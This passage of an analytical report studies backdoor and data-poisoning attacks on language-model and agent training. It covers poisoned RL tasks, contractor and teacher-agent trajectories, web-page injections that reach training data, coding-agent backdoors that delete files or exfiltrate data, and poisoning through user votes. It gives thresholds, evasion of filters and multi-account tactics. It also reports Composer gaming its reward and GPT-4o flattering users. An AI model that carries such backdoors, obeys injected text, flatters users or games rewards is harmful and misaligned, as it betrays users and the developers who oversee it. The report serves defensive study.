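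*Backdoors in RLVR* allows a rough comparison between training stages. About 50 poisoned SFT examples had as much effect as 200 poisoned reinforcement learning tasks, while poisoning 5% of the preference data produced the weakest backdoor of the three. The reinforcement learning backdoor was harder to remove than the SFT one. On the smallest Qwen model, two backdoor defences cut the SFT backdoor's success rate from 79% to 29% and 24%, but reduced the reinforcement learning backdoor's only from 69% to 57% and 61%.

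### The price of 200 tasks

At $200 to $2,000 each, 200 tasks cost between $40,000 and $400,000. A developer could therefore pay for the entire attack through an ordinary contract. Training on the tasks would cost the developer even more, about $480,000, based on the environment company Mechanize's estimate that each task uses about $2,400 of computing power.

The same prices make poisoned tasks hard to hide. At $2,000 per task, a $400,000 contract buys only 200 tasks, so an attacker who needs 200 poisoned tasks would have to poison the whole delivery. At $200 per task, the contract buys 2,000, of which one in ten would be poisoned, and a reviewer who read 20 at random would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one. The same 200 would be much harder to find among the tens of thousands of examples in an SFT delivery. High prices also give the buyer a reason to inspect each task, since a few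 minutes of an expert's time costs little compared with the task and the computing power it will use.

An attacker can hide poisoned tasks more easily in large deliveries of cheap tasks. A $2 million contract would buy 10,000 tasks at $200 each, bringing the share down to 2%. Simple mathematics problems are even easier to produce in bulk because they need no simulated workplace. Some environments are free, such as those the company Prime Intellect publishes in an open collection. An attacker would not need to win a contract to supply free tasks.

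### When the simulated world does the rewarding

An environment can also teach a bad habit when nobody has tampered with the prompt or the grader, because it determines which actions lead to success. The best evidence comes from games and robots, not language models. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes training an agent against an opponent controlled by an attacker in the Atari games Pong, Boxing and Surround. The opponent made only legal moves and could not alter the agent's scores. It occasionally signaled through its moves, and if the agent responded as the attacker wanted, the opponent began to lose on purpose, so the agent learned that the response led to winning.

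When the chance of starting a signal was set at 3%, the trained agents gave the planted response to between 31% and 91% of signals. The median across twelve combinations of game, training method and network was about 51%, though the abstract highlights the top of the range. Agents with memory of earlier moves were more vulnerable in every comparison. In one test, 128,000 more steps of clean play reduced the attack's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

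*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to that of a dishonest environment company. The attacker builds the simulator but can neither see nor change the rewards. If the agent ignores the trigger, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. Random actions do badly at almost any task, so the agent learns from the unaltered rewards to obey the trigger. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, and it carried over to a real wheeled robot, which sped up at an intersection and crashed when it encountered the trigger.

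These agents learned simple games or movements, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with many habits from earlier training. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many bought environments an attacker would need, but the mechanism does not depend on the type of agent. In the booking example, the attacker would make the pages fail for every hotel outside the favoured chain. The model would learn to book with that chain because only those bookings succeed, and the grader would correctly record a completed reservation. A tester who noticed the failures would probably report them as an ordinary bug in a copied website.

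## Agent demonstrations and recorded work

Besides letting agents learn by trial and error in environments, developers train them on trajectories, which are records of tasks that a person or another model has already done. Each trajectory alternates between an observation, such as a web page or the output of a command, and the action that followed, such as a click or another command. Fine-tuning on trajectories works like other SFT, with actions in place of answers. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) explains that the observations serve only as context, as a prompt does. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs a trigger in an observation and a harmful action after it. The trigger is usually easier to plant, since web pages, emails and tool outputs are full of text that outsiders wrote. Whether the attacker can also get the harmful action into the trajectory depends on who performed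 the task.

### Contractors, teacher agents and staff

Contractors can perform tasks on real or copied software while a program records each step. Because contractors choose the actions, a dishonest one can carry out a harmful action whenever a chosen trigger is on the screen. A developer or vendor can screen contractors, but screening helps only if the person who passed also does the work. If that person lends or sells the account, a stranger's recordings will appear under the vetted worker's name.

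Teacher agents cost less than human demonstrators. The March 2026 version of *Malice in Agentland* describes developers increasingly replacing human demonstrations with records of a strong model at work. One method, NNetNav, has hundreds of explorer agents with different personalities browse websites. Every few steps, another model reviews an explorer's actions and writes a goal that they would serve. A further model scores the result, and the method keeps only the records with high scores. Syros and colleagues had one of Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5 models solve about 2,400 coding tasks and used the records to train smaller ones. This data is synthetic, but the teacher reads outside material while producing it.

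Developers can also record ordinary work. DeepSeek builds coding tasks from the sessions of its employees and partners. Meta went further with its Model Capability Initiative, announced to staff in April 2026. The programme logged employees' keystrokes and mouse movements. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta told employees that its models still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, and some feared it would capture passwords or immigration documents. Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) reports that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

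*Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 22 June that Meta had paused the programme altogether. A Meta engineer had discovered that people across the company could open the recordings, which included private conversations. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

Reading the recordings could help an attacker choose a trigger from the file names, menus and messages that the staff see every day, but, as with the prompts stolen from model providers, it would not poison the data. The employees had the most direct way to tamper with it. One who resented the programme could have filled the recordings with pointless clicks, but that would only have added noise, because a backdoor requires many examples of the same unusual response to the same trigger.

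A vendor could also buy the emails, support tickets and documents of a company that has closed. The people who wrote them had no reason to expect a model to learn from them, so few would have planted poisoned text. The risk comes between the closure and the sale, when whoever holds the archive could edit it and the employees who might recognise a forged message have left.

Text that a web page hides from human readers also affects these sources differently. A contractor or employee never sees it, so it cannot change what they do, although it may end up in the recording if the software saves the page's code. A teacher agent reads the hidden text and may obey it.

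### A hundred poisoned conversations

*Malice in Agentland* tests three ways of attacking an agent's training. In the first, direct data poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the training trajectories. In the second, the attacker publishes a model that already contains a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. In the third, environment poisoning, the attacker manipulates a page or tool that a teacher agent uses, without touching the dataset.

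The researchers used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves a simulated customer by calling tools, for example to change a shop order. In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on websites. The planted behaviour was always to send private information, such as the customer's details or the user's goal, to a server chosen by the attacker.

To test direct poisoning on τ-Bench, the researchers had Qwen-2.5-72B act as the shop's agent and GPT-4o as the customer, and kept about 4,000 records in which the agent completed the task. They then added poisoned records and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B. The backdoor never appeared with 40 poisoned records, but it appeared in 1% of test tasks with 80 and in 97% with 100.

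A threshold this sharp probably depends on details of the training run, so another developer might find it at 60 or 300. The researchers also kept the amount of clean data fixed, so the test doesn't show whether the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. In the web setting, where each sample is a single page and the action taken on it, the backdoor first had an effect with 225 poisoned samples, or 0.5% of the data. With 454, it succeeded in 99.1% of tasks.

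Larger students were no safer. The table gives the results on τ-Bench with 200 poisoned records, 5% of the data.

| Student | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion parameters | 33% | 47% |
| 7 billion | 35% | 99.7% |
| 14 billion | 41% | 99.7% |
| 32 billion | 52% | 99.7% |

All four models date from 2024, and frontier agents are probably much larger. The results provide no evidence that size protects a model, and little evidence about models that have already gone through long training as agents.

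Once the model had 7 billion parameters, the kind of trigger mattered more than model size. On WebArena, at a 5% poison share, a trigger made of natural-sounding text succeeded in 98.2% of tasks, while a random string of about the same length succeeded in 8.4%. Raising the share to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. An attacker therefore has little reason to use strange-looking triggers, which a reviewer would find most easily.

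Limits on how much each contractor can supply protect the developer only if each account belongs to a different person. Suppose 200 contractors each supply 20 of a dataset's 4,000 demonstrations. One dishonest contractor could poison at most 20, half the number that had no effect on τ-Bench. With five accounts, the same person could poison 100, and a reviewer who read one demonstration from each account would see five poisoned ones among 200. With 20 accounts, the attacker could reach the same 100 by poisoning only a quarter of each account's demonstrations, and the reviewer would still see about five.

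### How a web page reaches the training data

In environment poisoning, an attacker puts an instruction on a web page or in a tool's output, where a teacher agent will read it. The attacker needs no account and no access to the dataset. If the teacher obeys, its record contains the instruction followed by the harmful action. A developer who fine-tunes a student on that record teaches it to respond the same way. The attacker later places the same text where the finished agent will read it.

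With NNetNav, the record also has to pass the model that writes the goal and the model that scores the result. Both checks have a weakness because the goal is written after the steps are recorded. If the first model can describe a task that includes a harmful step, that step doesn't have to look like a departure from the task.

In the τ-Bench test, the instruction was in the output of a tool that appeared to log information for compliance, and 200 of 4,000 records were poisoned. On WebArena, where Llama-3.1-70B explored the sites, 1,242 of about 54,000 samples (2.3%) were poisoned. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the τ-Bench data and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the WebArena data, and tested whether each would obey the same injected text.

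| Benchmark | Obeyed before fine-tuning | Obeyed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena | 41% | 92% |

An ordinary prompt injection would explain the first column. The increase from the first column to the second shows that the attack persists after the session in which the teacher read the page, which is how the researchers distinguish it from prompt injection.

Some of the rise in the agent's obedience to the attacker may come from its greater competence. The Llama model completed only 0.6% of the ordinary web tasks before fine-tuning, compared with 16.3% afterwards, and an agent that can barely operate a browser will also fail at some of the attacker's requests. A student fine-tuned on clean trajectories would be a better comparison than one that was not fine-tuned. The attacker also still has to get the instruction in front of the finished agent, and a filter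 that blocks known injections at that point would stop the attack whatever the model has learned.

The age of the teacher may matter most. Let $v$ be the number of times a teacher meets the planted instruction, $c$ the chance that it obeys, and $p$ the chance that the record passes the later checks. The number of poisoned records is then about

$$N = v\,c\,p$$

Suppose the attacker wants 225 poisoned web samples and half of the records pass. A teacher that follows the instruction half the time would have to encounter it 900 times. One that follows it 1% of the time would have to encounter it 45,000 times, which would be hard to arrange and even harder to hide. It would also ignore the instruction about 44,500 times. Any of those records that enter the dataset would show the student the right response to the same text, and they would probably cancel the effect of the few poisoned ones. Results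 with Llama-3.1-70B, which came out in 2024, may greatly overstate what an attacker could do to a developer whose teacher resists such instructions well.

The attacker also needs the teacher to visit the page. A teacher that explores the live web can read text from anyone who publishes a page or posts a comment. If it explores copies of websites on the developer's own machines, an outsider has to get the text into the original site before someone copies it. The company that builds the copy has a better opportunity to insert text.

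### What filters leave behind

The researchers ran four general-purpose safety filters over the data from the environment attack. Each is a model that flags harmful or suspicious text.

| Filter | Web: poison caught | Web: clean data flagged | Tool use: poison caught | Tool use: clean data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
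| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

The best result, AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate, would still leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web samples (the paper says 372). That is more than the 225 that first had an effect in the direct poisoning test, and the researchers conclude that the attack would survive filtering.

This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The attack first had an effect at 225 samples, in a different dataset with a different trigger, and succeeded almost completely at 454. The 380 samples left after filtering fall between those numbers, and finding out how well the attack works at that level would require training a student model on the filtered data.

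The example also assumes that the developer deletes the flagged samples without reading them. AprielGuard would flag about 860 poisoned samples and no clean ones. Anyone who opened a few would see the same instruction and the same outside address, and a text search would find most of the remaining poisoned samples. To prevent this, the attacker would have to vary both the wording and the destination, which the experiment did not test. Varied wording might also make the behaviour harder to teach.

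Filtering would help the developer less with the tool-use data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the filter that caught the most, would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned records, well above the 100 that had planted a backdoor directly. It would also remove about half the clean data, because the shop's conversations contain many addresses and card details, which it flags. As a result, the poisoned share of the data would rise from 5% to nearly 8%.

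None of the filters caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned data, which contains no injected instruction. AprielGuard caught only 3.2% of the directly poisoned web data, so the 69.3% it caught in the environment attack probably came from recognising the injected text, not the harmful action. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught almost nothing in either attack. They did slightly worse on the web data when the injected instruction was present, and the researchers think the instruction manipulated the filters too. Sending data to a server is suspicious only if the user never asked for it, so a judge that reads the user's request alongside the action might do better. The researchers tried GPT-5 models in this role on finished agents. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on WebArena without a false alarm, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. A developer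 would have to test such a judge separately on each kind of work.

### Fine-tuning on clean data afterwards

For the second threat model, the researchers fine-tuned poisoned agents again, this time on clean data. On τ-Bench, they used between 1,000 and 5,000 examples, 70 of them from an airline's customer service and the rest from a general set of tool calls. The attack success rate stayed above 90%. On WebArena, they used the dataset from the original attack with the poison removed, and the rate stayed at 100%.

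These backdoors were unusually strong. The poison share was 50% in the τ-Bench agents and 25% in the WebArena agents, far more than a contractor could slip into someone else's dataset. The test models an attack by a malicious publisher who controls the whole training run, and it does not show whether a backdoor made from 100 records would last as long. Weaker backdoors may not last, since clean SFT cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*.

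A method that looks for backdoors in the model's weights did not help either. It flagged every malicious case, but also 97% of the harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of those on WebArena. The researchers blame the false alarms on the clean data they used to define normal behaviour, which differed from the test tasks. A developer who knew exactly how the agent would be used might calibrate the method better.

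All of these experiments stop at SFT. The researchers argue that later reinforcement learning would probably not remove the backdoor, because a poisoned agent still completes its tasks and so earns its reward.

### Coding agents

A backdoor in a coding agent can do more damage than one in a chatbot because the agent runs commands on its user's computer. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Three of those researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which appeared the same month and measures an attack of this kind.

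The attacker in *Kerkoporta* controls the entire fine-tuning run and publishes the model for others to download. Syros and colleagues used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before they act. When the trigger appeared in a file or file name, the poisoned agent was meant to delete the user's work, leak the commands the user typed, or open the computer to remote control.

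The researchers trained on the 2,400 clean trajectories plus about 600 or 1,200 poisoned ones. They paired each poisoned trajectory with a clean copy of the same work so that the model would react only to the trigger. On tasks like those in training, the attack succeeded at least 86% of the time with either amount. They also planted the trigger in five public code repositories that the model had not trained on. Average success in those repositories was between 33% and 63% with 600 poisoned trajectories, and 84% to 95% with 1,200.

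This suggests that an attacker would probably need more than the 100 records reported in *Malice in Agentland*. The τ-Bench test used new tasks but kept the same shop and tools, which makes it closer to the easier of the two tests in *Kerkoporta*. An attacker who poisons a vendor's data can't choose where the finished agent will work, so the attack would have to succeed in unfamiliar settings. Syros and colleagues conclude that a reliable backdoor in a modern, heavily trained model takes more than a few poisoned trajectories. Pallakonda and colleagues had similarly needed hundreds of poisoned examples to teach an agent to steal credentials.

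A reviewer could also easily spot the poisoned trajectories, because the agent openly mentions the trigger and the harmful command in its reasoning. When the researchers removed these remarks, success on the unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Searching the reasoning text would therefore catch the version that works. This protection may be temporary. The researchers cite other work by Giorgio Severi and colleagues in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless while its output served the attacker.

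After the poisoned SFT, the researchers briefly ran GRPO on clean coding tasks to restore the models' general ability. The table shows average scores on two coding benchmarks and the attack success rate on the unfamiliar repositories.

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| After poisoned SFT | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
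| After 12 steps of GRPO | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion parameters, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| After poisoned SFT | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| After 22 steps of GRPO | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues say the models recovered most or all of the loss. By these averages, that is true of the smaller model, but the larger one recovered very little, and its recovery looks better only if one leaves out the attempts that ran out of time. A user might still not suspect anything, because clean fine-tuning also lowers small coding models' scores by about five points, according to a finding the researchers cite.

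The backdoor barely changed during GRPO, which supports the prediction in *Malice in Agentland*. But 12 to 22 steps on at most 200 tasks is very little reinforcement learning, and the attacker designed the training to preserve the backdoor's usefulness. A developer who trained for thousands of steps would change the model much more, although the trigger would probably still be missing from the practice tasks.

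The backdoor's success rate also depended on the tools around the agent. The trajectories came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. In one comparison, the smaller model's backdoor worked 97% of the time in Claude Code, 74% in the open-source alternative Pi, and 37% in OpenAI's Codex, which has the model issue commands in a different form. A developer who converts a vendor's trajectories to its own tool format may therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing it exists.

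An attacker can exploit this dependence. In another version, the backdoor required both the trigger and one particular Claude Code tool. It worked 63% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one when the tool was available, and never worked without it. Developers often test agents in a stripped-down setup, where a backdoor like this would not activate even if a tester happened to include the trigger.

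### Poison that arrives before the demonstrations

A developer could check every trajectory and still end up with a poisoned agent, because the model may have been poisoned during pretraining. The pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues survived clean post-training, even though the attacker had no access to the post-training data and did not know how the developer would format it.

Their results show that training on clean demonstrations can bring out a backdoor already in the model. Straight after pretraining, the models rarely issued the malicious command because they had not yet learned to act as agents. The attack success rate jumped once clean SFT taught them the format for using tools. A developer who tested the pretrained model for this behaviour would have found little sign of it.

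Sample conversations are the natural form of poison in post-training, but they worked badly at this earlier stage. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, their final success rate was only 3.2% over 32 attempts, compared with 92.7% for documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. The researchers suggest that clean post-training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not correct a false belief about what a situation calls for. If so, an attacker would plant facts early and demonstrations late, and a filter for imitation chats in web text would miss the more dangerous documents.

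An attacker who writes web documents doesn't need a contractor's account or have to pass a screening test, but can do far less with far more text. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data took around 500,000 documents, compared with 100 records in the τ-Bench test. When the attack used only 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many documents scored lower, at 0.8%, so neither number is precise.

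Hu and colleagues treat post-training data as usually private and safe, so they look for a way to attack through pretraining. Their assumption holds best for trajectories that a developer's own staff record or that a teacher agent produces in a sealed environment. When a teacher agent explores the live web, an outsider who could publish documents for pretraining can also publish pages for the teacher to read. The outsider may need to succeed only a few hundred times, rather than publish half a million documents.

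## Learning from users after release

An outsider who wants to poison a teacher agent has to publish a page and hope the agent visits it. Users of a released model have a more direct way to poison its successors, because many developers train later models on deployment data. This data can include users' prompts, votes, corrections and records of which suggestions they kept. Almost anyone can open an account, often for free.

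Developers can use this data in four ways, and each gives a stranger a different amount of control:

| Use of the data | What a stranger controls | Likely delay before other users are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings as reward | The prompt and the vote, but not the answer | Weeks or months |
| Conversations as training examples | The prompt, the follow-up messages and, through them, part of the answer | Months |
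| Accepted or rejected actions as reward | The files the model works on, and whether its work stays in them | Hours, at the fastest |
| User problems as new tasks | The problem, and sometimes its files and tests | Months |

### What companies collect

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations and Codex coding tasks from individual accounts unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Anthropic trains on consumers' chats and coding sessions if they allow it, and gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose (Anthropic, 2025). It may also train on any conversation that a user rates, which it keeps for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Google trains on chats while the Keep Activity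 setting is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. If a user turns the setting off and then sends feedback, Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats.

Coding tools have similar rules. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on data from individual users of its Copilot assistant, including the outputs they accept or modify, unless they opt out, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions to train AI* (2026). GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts the stored contents of private repositories, but not the snippets that Copilot handles while someone works in one. Cursor may train on prompts, code and editing actions when a user turns off Privacy Mode, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

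OpenAI and GitHub exclude business accounts from training, at least by default, and Cursor's *Privacy and data* describes Privacy Mode as on by default for teams. These are the customers a developer knows best, since they have contracts and administrators. Much of the remaining data comes from unscreened individuals. Opt-outs also increase an attacker's share of the data, because the attacker will leave data sharing on. If four in five honest users opted out, that share would be about five times larger, though the number of poisoned items would stay the same.

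### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings have already helped make a released model worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

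In the GPT-4o case, the ratings came from ordinary users, not attackers, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI had also changed other things, such as how the model used memory. The case is good evidence that ratings can change a released model's behavior when many users share a preference, but weak evidence that a few hundred malicious ratings could do so.

The failure of OpenAI's checks is more relevant to poisoning. The model scored well on test datasets and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the scores and trial results and released the model. Such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a bias in those ratings can improve both the training reward and the trial result.

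By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The company could react quickly because the flattery appeared in everyday use. A backdoor that needed a trigger would draw few complaints, so the developer might never start a rollback.

### Poisoning a model with votes

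*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons why developers consider user ratings low-risk. Many honest votes should outweigh a few bad ones, preference training is supposed to change style more than knowledge, and users can't write the answers they rate. The paper tests all three assumptions with an attacker who can only send prompts and vote.

The attacker writes prompts that leave the model about equally likely to give a true or a false answer, then upvotes the false ones. A simplified calculation shows why even odds help. Let the model give the false answer with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, and let each false answer earn a reward of 1. The expected reward is then $p$, and it changes with $z$ at the rate

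$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%, so training on a rare answer starts about 25 times more slowly. In trials of the prompts, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, so an attacker would need about 230 prompts to collect 100 false answers to upvote.

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which were poisoned. They used KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single answers instead of pairs. They then asked the model questions without the attacker's prompts. Some questions offered two options and others were open-ended.

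| Planted content | Chosen when offered as an option | Appeared in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | No |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

For the financial news, the effect became statistically significant with 100 poisoned ratings. When the researchers mixed these with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely fell in any of the main experiments.

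The results for open-ended answers matter most, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between a true headline and a false one. The false facts did not appear in these answers even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, they appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was much easier to plant, probably because the model could already write both secure and insecure code, and the ratings only had to change which one it tended to write. The GPT-4o update fits this explanation, because a model can also flatter users before anyone rewards it for doing so.

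The danger may be smaller than the experiment suggests. The ordinary ratings came from a public dataset on other subjects, so few would have contradicted the poison, whereas real users would upvote many true answers on a popular subject. The attack was also much weaker under DPO, at 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones, although the researchers call the effects comparable. They simulated the votes with a program that assembled prompts, answers and ratings, and they could not test commercial developers' filters.

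### Conversations as training examples

A developer who trained on raw conversations would give users almost as much control over the training data as contractors who write answers, since a user can ask the model to repeat or rewrite a supplied text. Google describes a more cautious practice, in which human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, assess the answers and suggest better ones. Users still supply the questions, but trained reviewers write the improved answers.

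*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, published in March 2026, describes a method that trains a model on users' replies. It compares the model's original answer with what the model would have written had it already seen the user's next message, and trains it on the difference. For example, if a user replies that the museum closes at six, the model learns to give six as the closing time. Using real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, the method improved results on standard benchmarks without ratings or a reward model. But a reply can give an attacker more influence than a vote, because the attacker can write a false correction instead of waiting for the model to produce a false answer.

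*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes learning only the changes that a user's message supports, and only for the relevant kinds of task. This might stop a remark about one museum from changing answers about another. The method would not detect that a remark was false, so the developer would still need another way to check facts. An AI judge could do some of the checking, but it would have the same weaknesses as AI judges used elsewhere in training.

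Conversations from one product can shape a model with much wider uses. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. The model is also meant for finance and legal work, so a behavior planted through coding sessions could in principle affect people who never write code. An old snapshot of Cursor's own code also got into the training data by accident and gave the model an advantage on the company's benchmark. If a developer can miss its own code, it could also miss a few hundred poisoned sessions in a dataset this large.

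### Accepted and rejected actions

Cursor has published the clearest account of how a company retrains its models on live use. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed its coding tool Grok Build (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026).

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

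$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make suggestions that users have more than a 25% chance of accepting. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The tool handled over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million per cycle. Jackson and colleagues contrast this pace with that of most other developers, which release a new model every few months.

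Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle used billions of tokens, and each new version had to show no significant drop on a set of tests. Both accounts concern earlier models, so the schedule may have changed.

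An outside attacker could try to influence this reward by keeping insecure code and rejecting secure code. Because the attacker owns the project, they could also fill it with files that make insecure code a natural continuation. Software on the user's own computer records the behaviour that Cursor turns into rewards, so the attacker might be able to automate the whole process. Honest users would not necessarily counteract this, because many accept working code without noticing that it is insecure.

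Composer learned to exploit weaknesses in its reward system without an attacker's involvement. Training at first discarded examples with invalid commands, and the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, and the rate of edits fell until staff noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such faults are harder to hide in live training because real users want their work done. This is a good argument about faults that annoy users, but it doesn't cover a weak security setting in a working program, which would not annoy anyone.

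### User problems as new tasks

A problem that a user brings to a model can also become a practice task for reinforcement learning. Business customers can choose to share their evaluation and fine-tuning data, which OpenAI uses to inform later training, but sharing is off by default. An evaluation usually includes reference answers or grading rules, so a customer could supply both a task and a way to score it. Codex users have a separate setting that allows OpenAI to train on full environments.

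Adding many clean tasks might not dilute such an attack. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as strong after training on the poisoned tasks and clean mathematics tasks together (67.1%) as after training on the poisoned tasks alone (66.5%). But the attackers in that study wrote and pre-tested every poisoned task themselves, whereas a developer who builds a task from a user's problem will often rewrite it, add tests, and discard it if models always pass or always fail. Of the four uses, building tasks from users' problems probably gives a developer the most opportunities to remove poison by accident.

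### An invented example of count and share

Suppose a chatbot's users rate 10 million answers between two updates. The developer trains on a random 5% of the ratings, or 500,000, and counts at most five ratings from any account. One attack works whenever 100 poisoned ratings reach training, and another needs 5% of the ratings to be poisoned. These numbers are invented, although 100 is close to what Hillel and colleagues needed for an effect on two-option questions.

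| | Attack that needs 100 ratings | Attack that needs 5% of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned ratings that must reach training | 100 | 25,000 |
| Votes the attacker must cast | About 2,000 | About 500,000 |
| Accounts the attacker needs | 400 | 100,000 |

The volume of honest ratings makes the second attack impractical for most people. It helps against the first only because it lets the developer discard most ratings. If the developer used all 10 million, 20 accounts would be enough for the first attack.

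Which attack is the better model for a real system depends partly on how the developer handles extra data. In plain gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$ and batches of $B$ examples, $n_p$ poisoned examples that all push the model in the same direction $g$ move it in total by roughly

$$\frac{\eta\, n_p}{B}\, g$$

The amount of honest data doesn't appear in this formula. More traffic doesn't weaken the poison if it only adds training steps, unless honest users' ratings counteract it, but larger batches at the same learning rate would reduce the effect of each poisoned example. The effective batches in *LLM Hypnosis* held only 33 examples, while Composer's live training needs large batches because the signal is noisy. Live training may therefore resist a small number of bad ratings better than that experiment suggests, though a direct test would be more convincing than this calculation.

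### Protections that fit user data

Limits on each account work only if accounts are hard to get. In the invented example, an attacker might need little more than time to open 400 free accounts. If votes counted only from subscribers who paid $20 a month, the same number would cost $8,000 a month. That would deter a prankster but not a company that wanted favourable recommendations. OpenAI's response to the flattery problem may also help. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first description of the problem, the company said it planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. An attacker would then have to keep fake accounts active and believable for longer.

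Developers can also look for agreement among unrelated users. An attacker's votes would cluster around one subject. The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* already contained the answer the attacker wanted, which also makes them easier to spot. A developer could exclude ratings of answers that mostly repeat the user's text. This would also remove ratings from some honest requests to edit or translate text, and it would not stop an attacker who found a less obvious way to draw out the same answer.

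Privacy rules can make these checks harder. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. Anyone examining the data afterwards may be unable to tell whether 200 similar votes came from 200 people or from one, so the developer has to apply account limits and search for groups of fake accounts before removing the IDs.

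Waiting before training on new data gives the developer time for that search and makes the attacker's job harder. With a new version every two hours, an attacker can check the result and adjust the attack up to 12 times a day. OpenAI released five major GPT-4o updates in roughly a year, which would have allowed only a few attempts, with many other changes in between. But live reinforcement learning depends on fresh data. Jackson and colleagues explain that training on the behaviour of an older version makes progress harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. Cursor would lose much of the method's benefit if it held its data back for a month.

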